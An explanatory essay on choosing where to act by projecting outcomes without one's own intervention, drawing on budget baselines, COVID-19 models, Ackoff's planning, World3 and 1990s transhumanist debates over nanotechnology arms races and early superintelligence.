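# Projecting the future without one's own intervention to decide where to act

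## What the method asks and what it needs

People who want to change how events turn out can decide where to act by first projecting what would happen if they did nothing, then looking for the point where their effort would change that course most. The first step produces a no-intervention projection. Leverage is how much a given amount of effort changes the expected value of the outcome compared with that projection. Budget offices, climate scientists and epidemiologists all use such projections, usually calling them "baselines", and some charities reason the same way when they ask what a donation adds.

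The method also appears in early thinking about artificial intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) asked what would happen to the world at the current rate of progress and with no intervention. He predicted that weapons built with molecular nanotechnology would destroy it, and concluded that somebody had to build AI first. Molecular nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler described it, is the proposed use of programmable machines to build objects atom by atom. Yudkowsky hoped to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of intelligence greater than human, through a seed AI. This is a program that starts out less able than a person and keeps redesigning itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it exceeds human intelligence.

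Yudkowsky wrote for a small audience that already took such ideas seriously. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. The Extropians, a branch of that movement, took their principles from the philosopher Max More, expected science to let people live indefinitely some day, and were generally optimistic about the future.

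### The three steps

The actor first writes down how events would unfold without their intervention. The projection must specify whose intervention is left out, because removing a government from an epidemic changes a great deal, while removing one of its advisers may change nothing. It also needs an end date and some measure of which outcomes are better, since leverage has no meaning without such a measure.

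The actor then looks along the projected course for points where it could go differently. An event is kept if the outcome depends on it and the actor can influence it. This rules out many important events, because some are beyond the actor's reach and others will go well without the actor.

Last, the actor compares the possible changes by effect per unit of effort. When outcomes are uncertain, the effect is the shift in probability multiplied by the difference in value between the futures at stake. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the absolute probabilities then don't matter. Cutting the chance of a given catastrophe from 90% to 89% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. People naturally tend to work on whatever seems most likely or most alarming, even though neither shows how much difference their effort would make.

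### Two diseases

Suppose a foundation has one grant to give and two diseases to choose between. The first strikes 10,000 people a year. Researchers are on course to cure it in 2030, and the grant would bring the cure forward to 2029. The second strikes 4,000 people a year. Its cure is on course for 2050, and the grant would bring it forward to 2045.

One year at 10,000 cases a year is 10,000 cases prevented, and five years at 4,000 is 20,000. The grant therefore does twice as much good when spent on the second disease, even though it causes less than half as many cases a year. But if the second cure needed three times the money, each grant's worth of spending on it would prevent only about 6,700 cases, and the first disease would be the better choice.

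Now suppose another donor would have funded the second cure anyway. The cure arrives in 2045 with or without the foundation, so the foundation's gain there is zero. In practice the foundation can only estimate the probability *p* that the other donor will step in, which makes its expected gain 20,000 × (1 − *p*) cases. The choice therefore depends on a guess about the other donor's plans. The two diseases tie when *p* is 50%, and at 60% the second is worth 8,000 cases, less than the first.

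The figure of zero counts only cases of the second disease, so it leaves out what the other donor does with the money it keeps if the foundation pays. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a similar case in fundraising. Total giving is roughly constant as a share of national income, so if someone raises £1,000 for one charity, another charity would most likely have received that money eventually. The fundraiser has added only the difference between what the two charities would achieve with it, which can be negative. Similarly, if the other donor spends the freed money on the first disease, and it prevents as many cases there as the foundation's money would have, the foundation's grant has prevented 10,000 cases.

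An actor's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the actor acts and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers neglected problems, because in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the same work soon afterwards.

### Projections, forecasts and warnings

A forecast describes what will happen, taking into account what everyone will do, including the forecaster. A no-intervention projection deliberately leaves out the forecaster's own intervention, so it can be sound and still never come true. If the foundation projects that the first cure will arrive in 2030 without its help, then pays for a cure that arrives in 2029, the earlier date doesn't refute the projection.

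Budget officials already make projections this way. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency's ten-year projections assume that current US laws on spending and revenue will generally stay in place, and its analysts do not try to predict how Congress might amend them. Because Congress amends laws often, the projections work better as a benchmark than as a forecast, and lawmakers can use them to see what a bill would change. The IPCC (2014), the United Nations' panel on climate change, likewise describes its baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" and says they are not predictions.

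It is easy to turn a projection into a forecast by accident. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, which accompanies its climate data, this happens as soon as somebody brands the projection "most likely". Something like this happened in March 2020, when researchers at Imperial College London estimated what COVID-19 would do in Britain and the United States if it ran unchecked. *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, gives the results as 81% of both populations infected, about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The Imperial researchers stated that these figures assumed the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behavior". A trade magazine reprinted those words but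 left the condition out of its headline, *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of US population*.

A warning has the same logical form as a no-intervention projection but a different purpose, because whoever issues it hopes that somebody will act and make it false. The White House budget office's *Current Services Estimates* for the 2027 budget presents the baseline both as a benchmark for proposals and as a way to warn of trouble ahead if policy does not change.

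A warning and a forecast about the same danger can therefore give very different numbers without either being wrong. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing both the chance of disaster if nobody responds and the chance given the expected response. Readers who confuse the two are prone to what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, underestimating how far people will act to avoid a disaster they can see coming. The essay adds that conditional figures would show decision-makers how much they could change. This is true of decision-makers collectively but overstates what a single one could change, because the gap between the two numbers measures everybody's response, and most of that response may come from other people.

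A plan is a fourth category. Yudkowsky called his plan an "interventionist timeline" and told readers that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it. Its dates were targets he wanted to meet.

### What "without intervention" can mean

"Without one's own intervention" can mean that the actor is gone and everyone else responds freely, that everyone carries on as now, or that nobody responds to the danger at all. Writers shift between these meanings, and each gives a different baseline.

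80,000 Hours gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but clumsily damages the victim's spine. The victim would have recovered fully under the paramedics' care. The bystander has saved a life compared with a world in which nobody treats the victim, but has injured someone compared with a world in which only the bystander is missing.

Imperial's figures for COVID-19 assume that nobody responds to the epidemic. In *The effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical interventions in reducing the COVID-19 contagion*, Galanis, Di Guilmi and colleagues (2021) asked what would have happened in the United Kingdom if the government had done nothing but people had still protected themselves. The standard epidemic model moves people from susceptible to exposed to infected to removed, and its transmission rate falls only when the government imposes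 measures. Galanis and colleagues let the rate fall as the previous day's confirmed cases rose, because Google mobility data had shown people staying at home before they were ordered to. With no government measures in either model, theirs projected several orders of magnitude fewer infections than the standard one.

The exact size of that gap is somewhat doubtful because it rests on a straight-line relation between reported cases and human contact, fitted to one country's first wave. The direction is better supported. Yang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025), in *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, found that much of the fall in mobility across the 50 US states came before the states' lockdown orders. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* estimated that the slowdown before lockdown in Spain reduced deaths by over 30%.

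If a government compares its lockdown with a projection in which people take no precautions of their own, it will overestimate its leverage, because it credits the lockdown with precautions that people would have taken anyway. Correcting for this lowers the estimate, but not to zero. Galanis and colleagues still found that early measures prevented a large number of infections.

Even when everyone else is left to "respond freely", their response depends on what they know, and some of that comes from the actor. Yang and colleagues estimated that if the whole United States had reacted to case reports as weakly as West Virginia did, over 240,000 more people would have died before June 2020. They trace such differences partly to how far people believed the official figures. So anyone who removes a government from the projection has to decide whether to remove its case counts too. The public protects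 itself rather well if the counts stay, but removing them moves the baseline some distance back towards the one in which nobody responds.

Even the meaning that sounds simplest of the three, "everyone carries on as now", is ambiguous. Congress funds many US programmes one year at a time. Under a strict reading of current law, those programmes would spend what they had left and stop. Under the rule OMB follows, they instead continue at the present level plus inflation, which puts them at $2.3 trillion in 2036, about a fifth of all federal spending in the baseline for that year. Both projections assume "no change", either in the law or in the activity. The IPCC counts policies that governments have adopted or plan to adopt as part of the present course. Yudkowsky's "Current Rate No Singularity" dates also fit this meaning, since they hold the pace of progress at its present level.

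For the two diseases, the estimated gains depend heavily on the assumption about what others will do. The original figures are based on everyone carrying on as now. If the foundation is gone and the other donor is free to act, the gain for the second disease disappears. If nobody else works on either disease, there is no cure without the foundation, and the grant seems to prevent 71 years of the first disease and 55 years of the second by 2100.

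| Baseline | Gain from the first disease | Gain from the second disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone carries on as now | 10,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
| Foundation absent, other donor steps in | 10,000 cases | 0 |
| Nobody works on either disease, counted to 2100 | 710,000 cases | 220,000 cases |

The second disease is the better choice if everyone carries on as now, but the first is better on the other two baselines. The bottom row also contains a common mistake. Its cure dates of 2029 and 2045 depend on the work of all the other researchers, while its baseline assumes those researchers have stopped working. A fair comparison makes the same assumptions about other people with and without the actor's intervention, except where the intervention itself changes what they do.

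Even careful institutions find it awkward to project a future without their own intervention. OMB uses one set of economic assumptions for the baseline and for the President's proposals, so that the difference between them reflects policy alone. But it derives those assumptions by supposing that the proposals will pass, so the "no change" budget assumes an economy that the changes have already shaped. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, makes a related complaint that epidemic models produce the "do something" curve by adjusting the parameters of the "do nothing" curve. Comparing the two curves therefore means comparing two hypothetical worlds, and it shows the effect of real action only if the adjustments are right.

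The best baseline for deciding where to act removes only the actor and lets everyone else respond as they would, because that is the choice the actor faces. It is also the hardest to build, since it requires predicting what everyone else will do. Assuming that everyone carries on as now is a reasonable substitute when others are slow to react or hard to predict. A baseline in which nobody responds is useful for showing how large a danger is, but it nearly always makes the actor's intervention look more valuable than it is. Even after someone has acted, a good deal of doubt often remains about what would have happened otherwise, as the EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* notes.

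## Reference projections and leverage points in planning, 1970 to 1999

Well before Yudkowsky wrote his plan, other planners decided what to change by projecting a future in which everyone carried on as they were. Russell Ackoff, a management scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, did this for companies. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, and Donella Meadows, whom he trained, did the same for the world economy.

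### How an organisation would destroy itself

Ackoff called the interacting threats and opportunities that an organisation faces a "mess", and his planning process usually began by formulating it. *A Brief Guide to Interactive Planning and Idealized Design* (Ackoff, 2001) divides this work into four parts. A systems analysis describes in detail how the organisation operates now. An obstruction analysis identifies what holds it back, such as internal conflicts. Reference projections extend particular quantities, such as cash flow, into the future. The reference scenario combines these into an account of how and why the organisation would destroy itself.

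A reference projection assumes that the organisation changes none of its plans or policies and that its environment develops exactly as it expects. Ackoff (1999), in *Re-Creating the Corporation*, points out that both assumptions are false, because nobody plans without intending to change something and every organisation expects surprises, but he didn't think this mattered. Ackoff, Magidson and Addison (2006), in *Idealized Design*, compare making such assumptions to carrying a spare tyre, which drivers do because a flat is possible, although most would forecast a trip without one.

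Ackoff held that every organisation, however successful, has a reference projection in which it ceases to exist, because an organisation that doesn't adapt to a changing environment will eventually fail. Planners use the projection to find the weakness that would cause the failure, which can be difficult. When the National Life Insurance Company tried the exercise in 1982, its first projections all showed continued success. Then a young woman in the accounting department noticed that cash flow was growing more slowly. Customers with old policies had the right to borrow against them at a low fixed rate, and more and more of them were doing so and investing the money elsewhere at a profit. The company renegotiated the policies so that the rate would follow the market.

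Ackoff's most detailed case is the American car industry. In 1960 Ford's planners drew up a plan to the year 2000 that assumed no fundamental change in the automobile. Ackoff and other outside advisers doubted the assumption, and tested it by following it through:

1. They took the Census Bureau's estimate of how many people would be old enough to drive in 2000, and worked out how many would actually drive.
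2. The trend gave 1.54 cars per driver. They lowered this figure, because some writers put the ceiling at one car each.
3. They projected that each car's yearly mileage would rise from about 11,800 to 13,200, with 62% of it in cities.
4. To keep congestion at its 1960 level, cities would need about 58,000 more lane miles of streets and expressways. The yearly cost was more than twelve times the most that anyone had ever spent on them.
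5. They then supposed that the government paid anyway. By 2000, streets and expressways would cover about 117% of the cities' surface.

These figures are inconsistent. A 12-foot lane 58,000 miles long covers about 130 square miles, less than half of New York City and far too little to pave every American city. Either the lane miles or the 117% must be wrong, or Ackoff left out a step. The cost estimate doesn't depend on the 117%, though, and it already made the plan look unrealistic.

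Cities could not accommodate the projected traffic, so Ackoff listed five possible outcomes: worse congestion, restrictions on cars, better public transport, redesigned cities and smaller cars. Ford did not believe the projection. Small cars then made up less than 1% of US sales, and by the time Ford responded, in the 1970s, small foreign cars had 18% of the market. This is a consultant's account of a client who ignored him, and it makes the projection look more specific than it was. Smaller cars were only one of the five outcomes, and worse congestion would have required no decision by anyone.

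Ackoff asked planners to design the organisation they would want today if they could have any they liked, and then to close all the gaps between that design and the reference scenario together, rather than look for the single point where effort would achieve most. The scenario showed them what to avoid and was also meant to frighten them. At Alcoa's plant in Tennessee, the planners wrote theirs as a report in an imitation of the local newspaper, dated four years ahead, announcing that the plant would close with the loss of 2,300 jobs. When copies leaked, workers overlooked the date, panicked and threatened to demonstrate. Ackoff took this as a sign of how realistic the scenario was, but the workers had also mistaken a projection for news, much as the headline writer did with Imperial's COVID-19 figures.

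### World3 and the standard run

Forrester built World2, a computer model of the world economy, at the request of the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. A team at MIT extended it into World3 and used that model for its report *The Limits to Growth* (1972), of which Meadows was lead author. Both models consist of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, and feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity leads to further change in that same quantity.

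World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, identify two loops that drive its growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more investment creates more industrial capital, which makes further investment possible. Other parts of the model limit growth. Farmland has a maximum area, and food production and industry both use up non-renewable resources. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes one loop that restrains growth, in which industrial output adds to pollution, pollution cuts food production, and less food slows population growth.

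The "standard run" covers 1900 to 2100 and keeps the relationships between these quantities unchanged. Population and industry grow exponentially until resources run short. Industrial output then falls, leaving less to invest in agriculture, so food runs short and the death rate rises. The book called this pattern "overshoot and collapse". It presented twelve scenarios, and the other runs changed some inputs to show the effect of each change.

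| Run | What changes | Result by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Nothing | Collapse from lack of resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial resources, plus recycling | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Much less pollution, much higher crop yields, record resource efficiency | Population levels off, with steep declines near the end |
| Stabilised world | Population, industrial output and resource use all level off | No collapse |

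The gap between the first and last rows is the combined leverage of everyone on Earth, far more than any one government or movement has.

### Whether the collapse was built in

Critics objected that the model's assumptions guaranteed its result. Some thought its assumptions about farmland and minerals were too pessimistic. Others, mostly economists, argued that it underestimated human ingenuity and left out prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and so encourage people to find substitutes. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that the method allowed "measurements without data".

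Suppose a mineral would last 100 years at the present rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, it lasts 47 years, and doubling the stock adds only 19 more. But if output grows by 3% a year while manufacturers need 5% less of the mineral per product each year, total use falls by about 2% a year and roughly half the original stock is never used. Continued growth eventually outweighs any one-off improvement, but not an improvement that compounds faster than growth, so a modeller who lets output compound but lets technology improve only once determines the result by that assumption.

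The *Limits to Growth* team replied that their scenarios were meant to show how the system behaves, not to make exact predictions, and that overshoot kept returning under different resource estimates, policies and assumptions. The first point is a fair answer to critics who treated the standard run as a failed forecast. The second is weaker, because all the runs share the same loops and the same kinds of limit, so their agreement is not independent evidence. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) makes a recent version of the original charge, arguing that the scenarios are designed so that every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse. Still, assumptions about technology did make a difference, as the comprehensive-technology run postponed the decline by decades but did not prevent it.

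Ackoff's defence of his own projections would be a better defence of World3. He conceded that failure followed from his assumptions, but said the projections were useful for learning how it would happen. For World3, that means learning whether resource depletion or pollution would stop growth first, and roughly when.

### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with 30 years of data in 2008 and 40 years in 2012, and both times the standard run fitted best. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used a later version of the model and somewhat different measures. The doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology runs fitted best in that comparison, and the stabilised world fitted worst, but the differences between scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant.

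Nebel and colleagues went further and adjusted the model itself. They varied 35 of its parameters one at a time, kept whichever value brought the model closest to eight sets of real data, and repeated the process. Their measure of error, the typical gap between model and data relative to the size of the data, was nearly the same for the standard run (0.332) and the run with doubled resources (0.347). Recalibration reduced it to 0.272. The recalibrated run still ends in collapse from lack of resources, beginning between 2024 and 2030, but pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

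The better fit involved raising the average lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to more than 110. It also involved raising the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to 102%, which is impossible if the figure is literally that share. The fit for food, resources and human welfare got worse.

A more serious problem is that the search produced different estimates of the original resource stock depending on its starting value. It settled slightly below the standard run's figure when it started there, and about 30% above that figure when it started from double. Fifty years of data therefore could not establish the size of the stock, which largely determines when the collapse comes. Nebel and colleagues accept that nobody should rely on the timing. They add that the model's relationships hold only while the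 curves are rising, since a collapse would rearrange the economy, so a close match with decades of growth is weak evidence about the decline.

*Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted the model to data from 1995 to 2012, found that people had invested more in reducing pollution and raising food production. If the collapse never comes, the standard run may have been wrong, or people may have prevented it by changing course.

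### The right lever, pushed the wrong way

Forrester thought finding the place to act was often the easy part. In one of his favourite stories, as Meadows recalled it, he would analyse a company and find a leverage point, perhaps in its inventory policy. He would then discover that everyone there already knew about it and was trying very hard to push it "in the wrong direction".

For example, a bicycle shop sells 50 bicycles a week, and an unusually busy week leaves it 20 short. Every week the owner orders enough to replace that week's sales and make up the whole shortfall, and the bicycles arrive two weeks later. A week after the first order, the shop is still 20 short, so the owner orders an extra 20 again. Once both orders arrive, the shop has 20 too many. The owner then cuts back for two weeks in a row, and the shortage returns.

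| Bicycles short, by week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the whole shortfall | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Orders a quarter of the shortfall | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Orders the whole shortfall, less bicycles already on order | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the reference projection, in which the owner's policy is unchanged and the swings repeat forever. The owner can see that the problem comes from how strongly orders respond to a shortfall. Responding harder is the natural remedy, but it makes the swings grow, and ordering 125% of the shortfall leaves the shop 43 short by week six. Responding more gently fixes the problem, though slowly.

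Companies do sometimes push a leverage point in the wrong direction, but Forrester's stories don't establish how common this is. They come from his own consulting, and companies that were already pushing the right way had less reason to hire him. His largest example was economic growth, which in his World2 model was the leverage point for poverty, hunger and environmental damage. Forrester concluded that governments should slow growth, while nearly all of them were trying to speed it up. The right direction depends on the disputed assumptions about technology. If growth pays for research that saves resources, slowing it could bring the shortage sooner.

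Meadows tried to rank the places where people can intervene. According to Belshaw's *TB872*, she wrote the first version, a list of nine, on a flip chart after growing frustrated at a meeting about new global trade rules. By 1999 she had expanded the list to twelve. The table runs from weakest to strongest, with an equivalent for the bicycle shop.

| Rank | Place to intervene | In the bicycle shop |
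|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers such as taxes and standards | The price of a bicycle |
| 11 | Size of reserves | A larger stockroom |
| 10 | Physical layout of stocks and flows | Where the warehouse stands |
| 9 | Length of delays | Faster delivery |
| 8 | Strength of the loops that correct errors | How strongly orders respond to a shortfall |
| 7 | Strength of the loops that drive growth | How much profit goes into advertising |
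| 6 | Who has what information | Whether the owner counts bicycles on order |
| 5 | Rules and incentives | What earns the manager a bonus |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | Whether staff may redesign the ordering |
| 3 | Goals | Whether the shop aims to expand or to stay small |
| 2 | The beliefs behind the system | The idea that a business must grow |
| 1 | The ability to step outside any set of beliefs | Willingness to give that idea up |

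The bicycle shop example supports one part of the ranking. Adjusting the owner's response (rank 8) still leaves the shop two bicycles short in week six. Counting the bicycles already on order (rank 6) solves the problem in week two, even though the owner orders as eagerly as before.

But the ranking is a rule of thumb that Meadows drew from experience, and it compares effects without accounting for the effort needed to achieve them. She warned that systems resist change more strongly at the higher points. The owner can start counting orders this afternoon, whereas persuading an industry to stop believing in growth might take a lifetime and fail. For someone with limited time or money, a point halfway up the list may well offer more leverage than one at the top.

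## Why transhumanists expected nanotechnology to end in catastrophe, 1986 to 1999

People who worried about nanotechnology in the 1980s and 1990s projected the future of nations much as Ackoff had projected that of companies. They assumed that governments would stay distrustful and keep arming against one another, then worked out what would happen if one new machine were introduced.

Drexler's proposed assembler was a molecule-sized machine that could build things, including more assemblers. *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) described both the abundance it could bring and the ways it could destroy life on Earth. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, is the fullest military version of the argument. Gubrud wrote it for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Members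 of the Extropians' mailing list took up the argument, though not all accepted it.

### From the first assembler to war

Gubrud saw no race yet, because nobody was close to building an assembler. He expected a race to begin once an assembler looked about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and Russia, China, India and Israel among those behind. Building one a few years early would cost a great deal, and following would cost much less, so several powers would probably succeed at about the same time. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a scenario in which trade rivalry makes countries keep their research secret. The technology then arrives as weapons, in the middle of an arms race, "with the quiet goal of preemptive use".

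The danger comes from how fast assemblers could multiply. Gubrud thought they might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. If two equal powers can both double their stock at that rate and one starts an hour earlier, it will have sixteen times as many assemblers as its rival for as long as both keep growing. But each side eventually runs out of matter or energy, perhaps within a day, and the rival catches up an hour after the leader reaches that limit. To use its advantage, the leader has to strike before then. The rival can work this out too, which gives it a reason to start first and in secret.

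Drexler and Gubrud thought that the peace between the nuclear superpowers depended on conditions that nanotechnology would remove. A country could fall several years behind in nuclear technology and still keep a rough balance, but with replicating machines, Drexler wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Inspectors could look for reactors and rare isotopes but not for microscopic replicators, and no clear line separates nanotechnology from ordinary biochemistry.

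Deterrence also requires that the victim of an attack can hit back. Gubrud expected assemblers to dig deep shelters for whole populations within days and build almost any number of interceptors, while insect-sized machines sabotaged the enemy's missiles. Submarines could no longer hide in a sea full of tiny sensors. Rival countries' machines would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and as their numbers grew, they would be closer together and a surprise attack would take less time. A country that feared all this might build hundreds of thousands or millions of nuclear warheads, but Gubrud thought even that balance might not hold.

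The other projected ending, besides war, was that replicators would escape or somebody would release them. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, which enthusiasts nicknamed "grey goo". He qualified the warning with "at least if we make no preparation", so it was not a forecast.

Grey goo is much the weaker of the two endings. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, blames the scare on a misreading of his book and explains that manufacturers don't need tiny self-replicating machines, because desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. That makes an accident less likely but does little to prevent an arms race. He estimates that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If that takes six hours and the products are more factories, one factory becomes about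 270 million in a week, as long as materials and power hold out. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a technical paper on the subject by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", whose title shows that the growth was still exponential.

### Staying ahead and building shields

Drexler chose his strategy by ruling out the alternatives, mostly by asking what everyone else would do. If one researcher quits, others carry on the work. If one country bans the research, a more repressive one takes the lead and could then seize and rule even "a nation of Gandhis", which no one can do with nuclear weapons alone. A worldwide ban would be almost impossible to verify. Enforcing it by conquest would mean fighting nuclear-armed states, then trusting the conqueror to give up its own research and watch the whole world for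 ever. A secret crash programme might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking while it still could. Even if the two blocs developed the technology together, they would end up evenly matched, but each would be safer if it attacked first.

He concluded that the democracies should cooperate to stay in the lead, avoid threatening anyone, delay the most dangerous applications and use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that would hunt down hostile replicators as white blood cells attack germs. Engineers and hobbyists would develop the shields in sealed laboratories with a working space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by a charge that would incinerate the contents if anybody broke in. Only results could leave the laboratories, so people could safely test shields against replicators inside them.

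Drexler argued that such defences could work because immune systems and police forces often hold out against attackers much like themselves. But he also assumed that the attackers would be weak, because the leading power would use its temporary advantage to stop any opponent from catching up. The shields would then face only what somebody could assemble in secret. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human design work.

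Drexler's plan therefore needs very capable AI by the time the shields are due and a decisive lead, which Gubrud thought no country was likely to get. If Gubrud was right, the shields would have to withstand a rival state with its own assemblers, and Drexler himself said the outcome of such a contest would be hard to predict.

### Treaties and relinquishment

Gubrud expected no clear leader, so he wanted to act before the race began, because governments could agree to limits and monitoring far more easily in peacetime than during a build-up. He proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground, early agreement on who owns the resources of space and the sea, and continued nuclear disarmament. He thought nations would eventually need a single security system.

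Gubrud replied to Drexler that verification would not require inspectors to find every microscopic device, because the main threat is a huge mass of weapons. Governments could let one another check that nobody was producing such a mass or preparing the facilities for it. This is reasonable for early assemblers, which he expected to need vats and special materials. It works less well for advanced ones, which by his own figures could expand a small stock into a full arsenal in about a day, leaving inspectors a day's warning at most. He also admitted that a serious crisis would probably make countries withdraw from a weak agreement.

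Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more worried about individuals. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas anyone with the right knowledge might misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology or robotics. He thought Drexler's shield was itself extremely dangerous because it could malfunction like an overactive immune system and attack the biosphere. The only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

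Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally; the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The United States had realised that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so its own research would end up arming others. The same reasoning fits nanotechnology rather well, but a ban would be harder to enforce. The biological programmes that governments gave up tended, as Joy noted, to be large military operations. Nanotechnology would be commercial, and if Joy was right that knowledge alone is enough to misuse it, inspectors would have to worry about every laboratory and eventually about what Drexler had called "some hacker in a basement". Joy accepted that verification would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with a loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

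The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that the technologies were inevitable. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. But a temporary delay can be valuable even if a technology is inevitable. Drexler also thought the technology was unstoppable, yet his plan included delaying it.

### Superweapons and superintelligence

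Yudkowsky became worried about nanotechnology between 1996 and 1998. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) told an enthusiast that the world of *The Diamond Age*, a novel about a society used to nanotechnology, was unlikely to come about because greater-than-human intelligence would appear first. A year later he was less sure which would come first. In a message from late 1998, which Billy Brown quoted and answered, he said his main reason for wanting AI quickly was "to beat the nanotechnologists". He added that if nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, grey goo would do it a few years later.

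*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes passages from an essay of the same period in which Yudkowsky explained his reasoning. He thought it virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse nanotechnology. He described the situation as "the race between superweapons and superintelligence", a phrase he took from Mitchell Porter, another member of the mailing list. Yudkowsky believed that civilisation would keep changing, through any number of wars and recoveries, until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, because those were the only two stable states.

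Suppose that superintelligence and extinction each have a fixed chance of occurring each year, and that either one ends the process. The chance that superintelligence comes first is then its yearly chance divided by the sum of the two yearly chances.

| Yearly chance of superintelligence | Yearly chance of extinction | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 4% | 1% | 80% |
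| 2% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 67% |

Only the ratio of the chance of superintelligence to the chance of extinction matters, so doubling the first helps exactly as much as halving the second. The two stable states therefore give no reason by themselves to hurry AI rather than hold back weapons. To justify hurrying AI, Yudkowsky also needed to assume that he couldn't hold weapons back. He told Brown that if he tried to slow nanotechnology, it would only end up with Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American company that wanted to build assemblers. Drexler had raised the same objection to local bans, but Yudkowsky used it to support a different plan.

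His argument also depended on counting superintelligence as a good outcome. He told the list that he would trust an AI over any human being, and he contrasted it with nanotechnology, which he called purely material and therefore amoral. Gubrud assumed instead that AI would do as its owners ordered. It would run mines, factories and armies without tiring or objecting, and could produce an uncontrollable arms race even without assemblers. He therefore preferred nearly the opposite order. He thought the worst case was nanotechnology arriving with or after advanced AI, whereas early assemblers might give the world time to understand self-replicating industry. Which order is safer depends mainly on whether the first powerful AI serves a government or acts on its own, and with what aims.

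There may be more than two stable states. A lasting security system of the kind Gubrud wanted would be another, if it worked, and so would shields that kept working. Drexler allowed that totalitarian policing could hold back nanotechnology indefinitely, though he doubted that anyone would stay vigilant forever and thought such policing about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to prevent.

### How fast, and in what kind of world

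Brown, who had never found grey goo plausible, replied that designing the machines would take too long. Even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, he wrote, and something like "smart matter" would have more distinct parts than present-day civilisation. Until somebody removed this bottleneck, progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead of the others.

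Brown was right that copying a machine and designing one are different problems. Gubrud's fifteen minutes is the time an assembler needs to copy itself, not the time engineers need to invent the next weapon. Counting parts probably exaggerates the difficulty of design, since engineers design a repeated part only once. Still, if Brown was even roughly right, a sudden leap from the first assembler to weapons that could destroy the planet looks unlikely, and so does the decisive lead that Drexler hoped the democracies would use well.

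The objection is much weaker against Gubrud, who also expected nobody to get far ahead and predicted war partly for that reason. Brown thought a large community of near-equals would restrain one another, while Gubrud thought near-equals with fast-growing arsenals would be tempted to strike first. Slow design supports Brown here because it gives governments time to see what their rivals are building, but design will stay slow only until AI can do it.

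Very little public evidence supported the short timetable. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity on the mailing list, and the economist Robin Hanson said that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would arrive and how fast things would then change. As far as Hanson knew, Drexler had never defended these opinions in public. Yudkowsky wrote in the same debate that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and relied on Drexler's assurance that extremely fast computers were possible. He added that if Drexler doubted anyone could program them, he would assure Drexler that it could be done.

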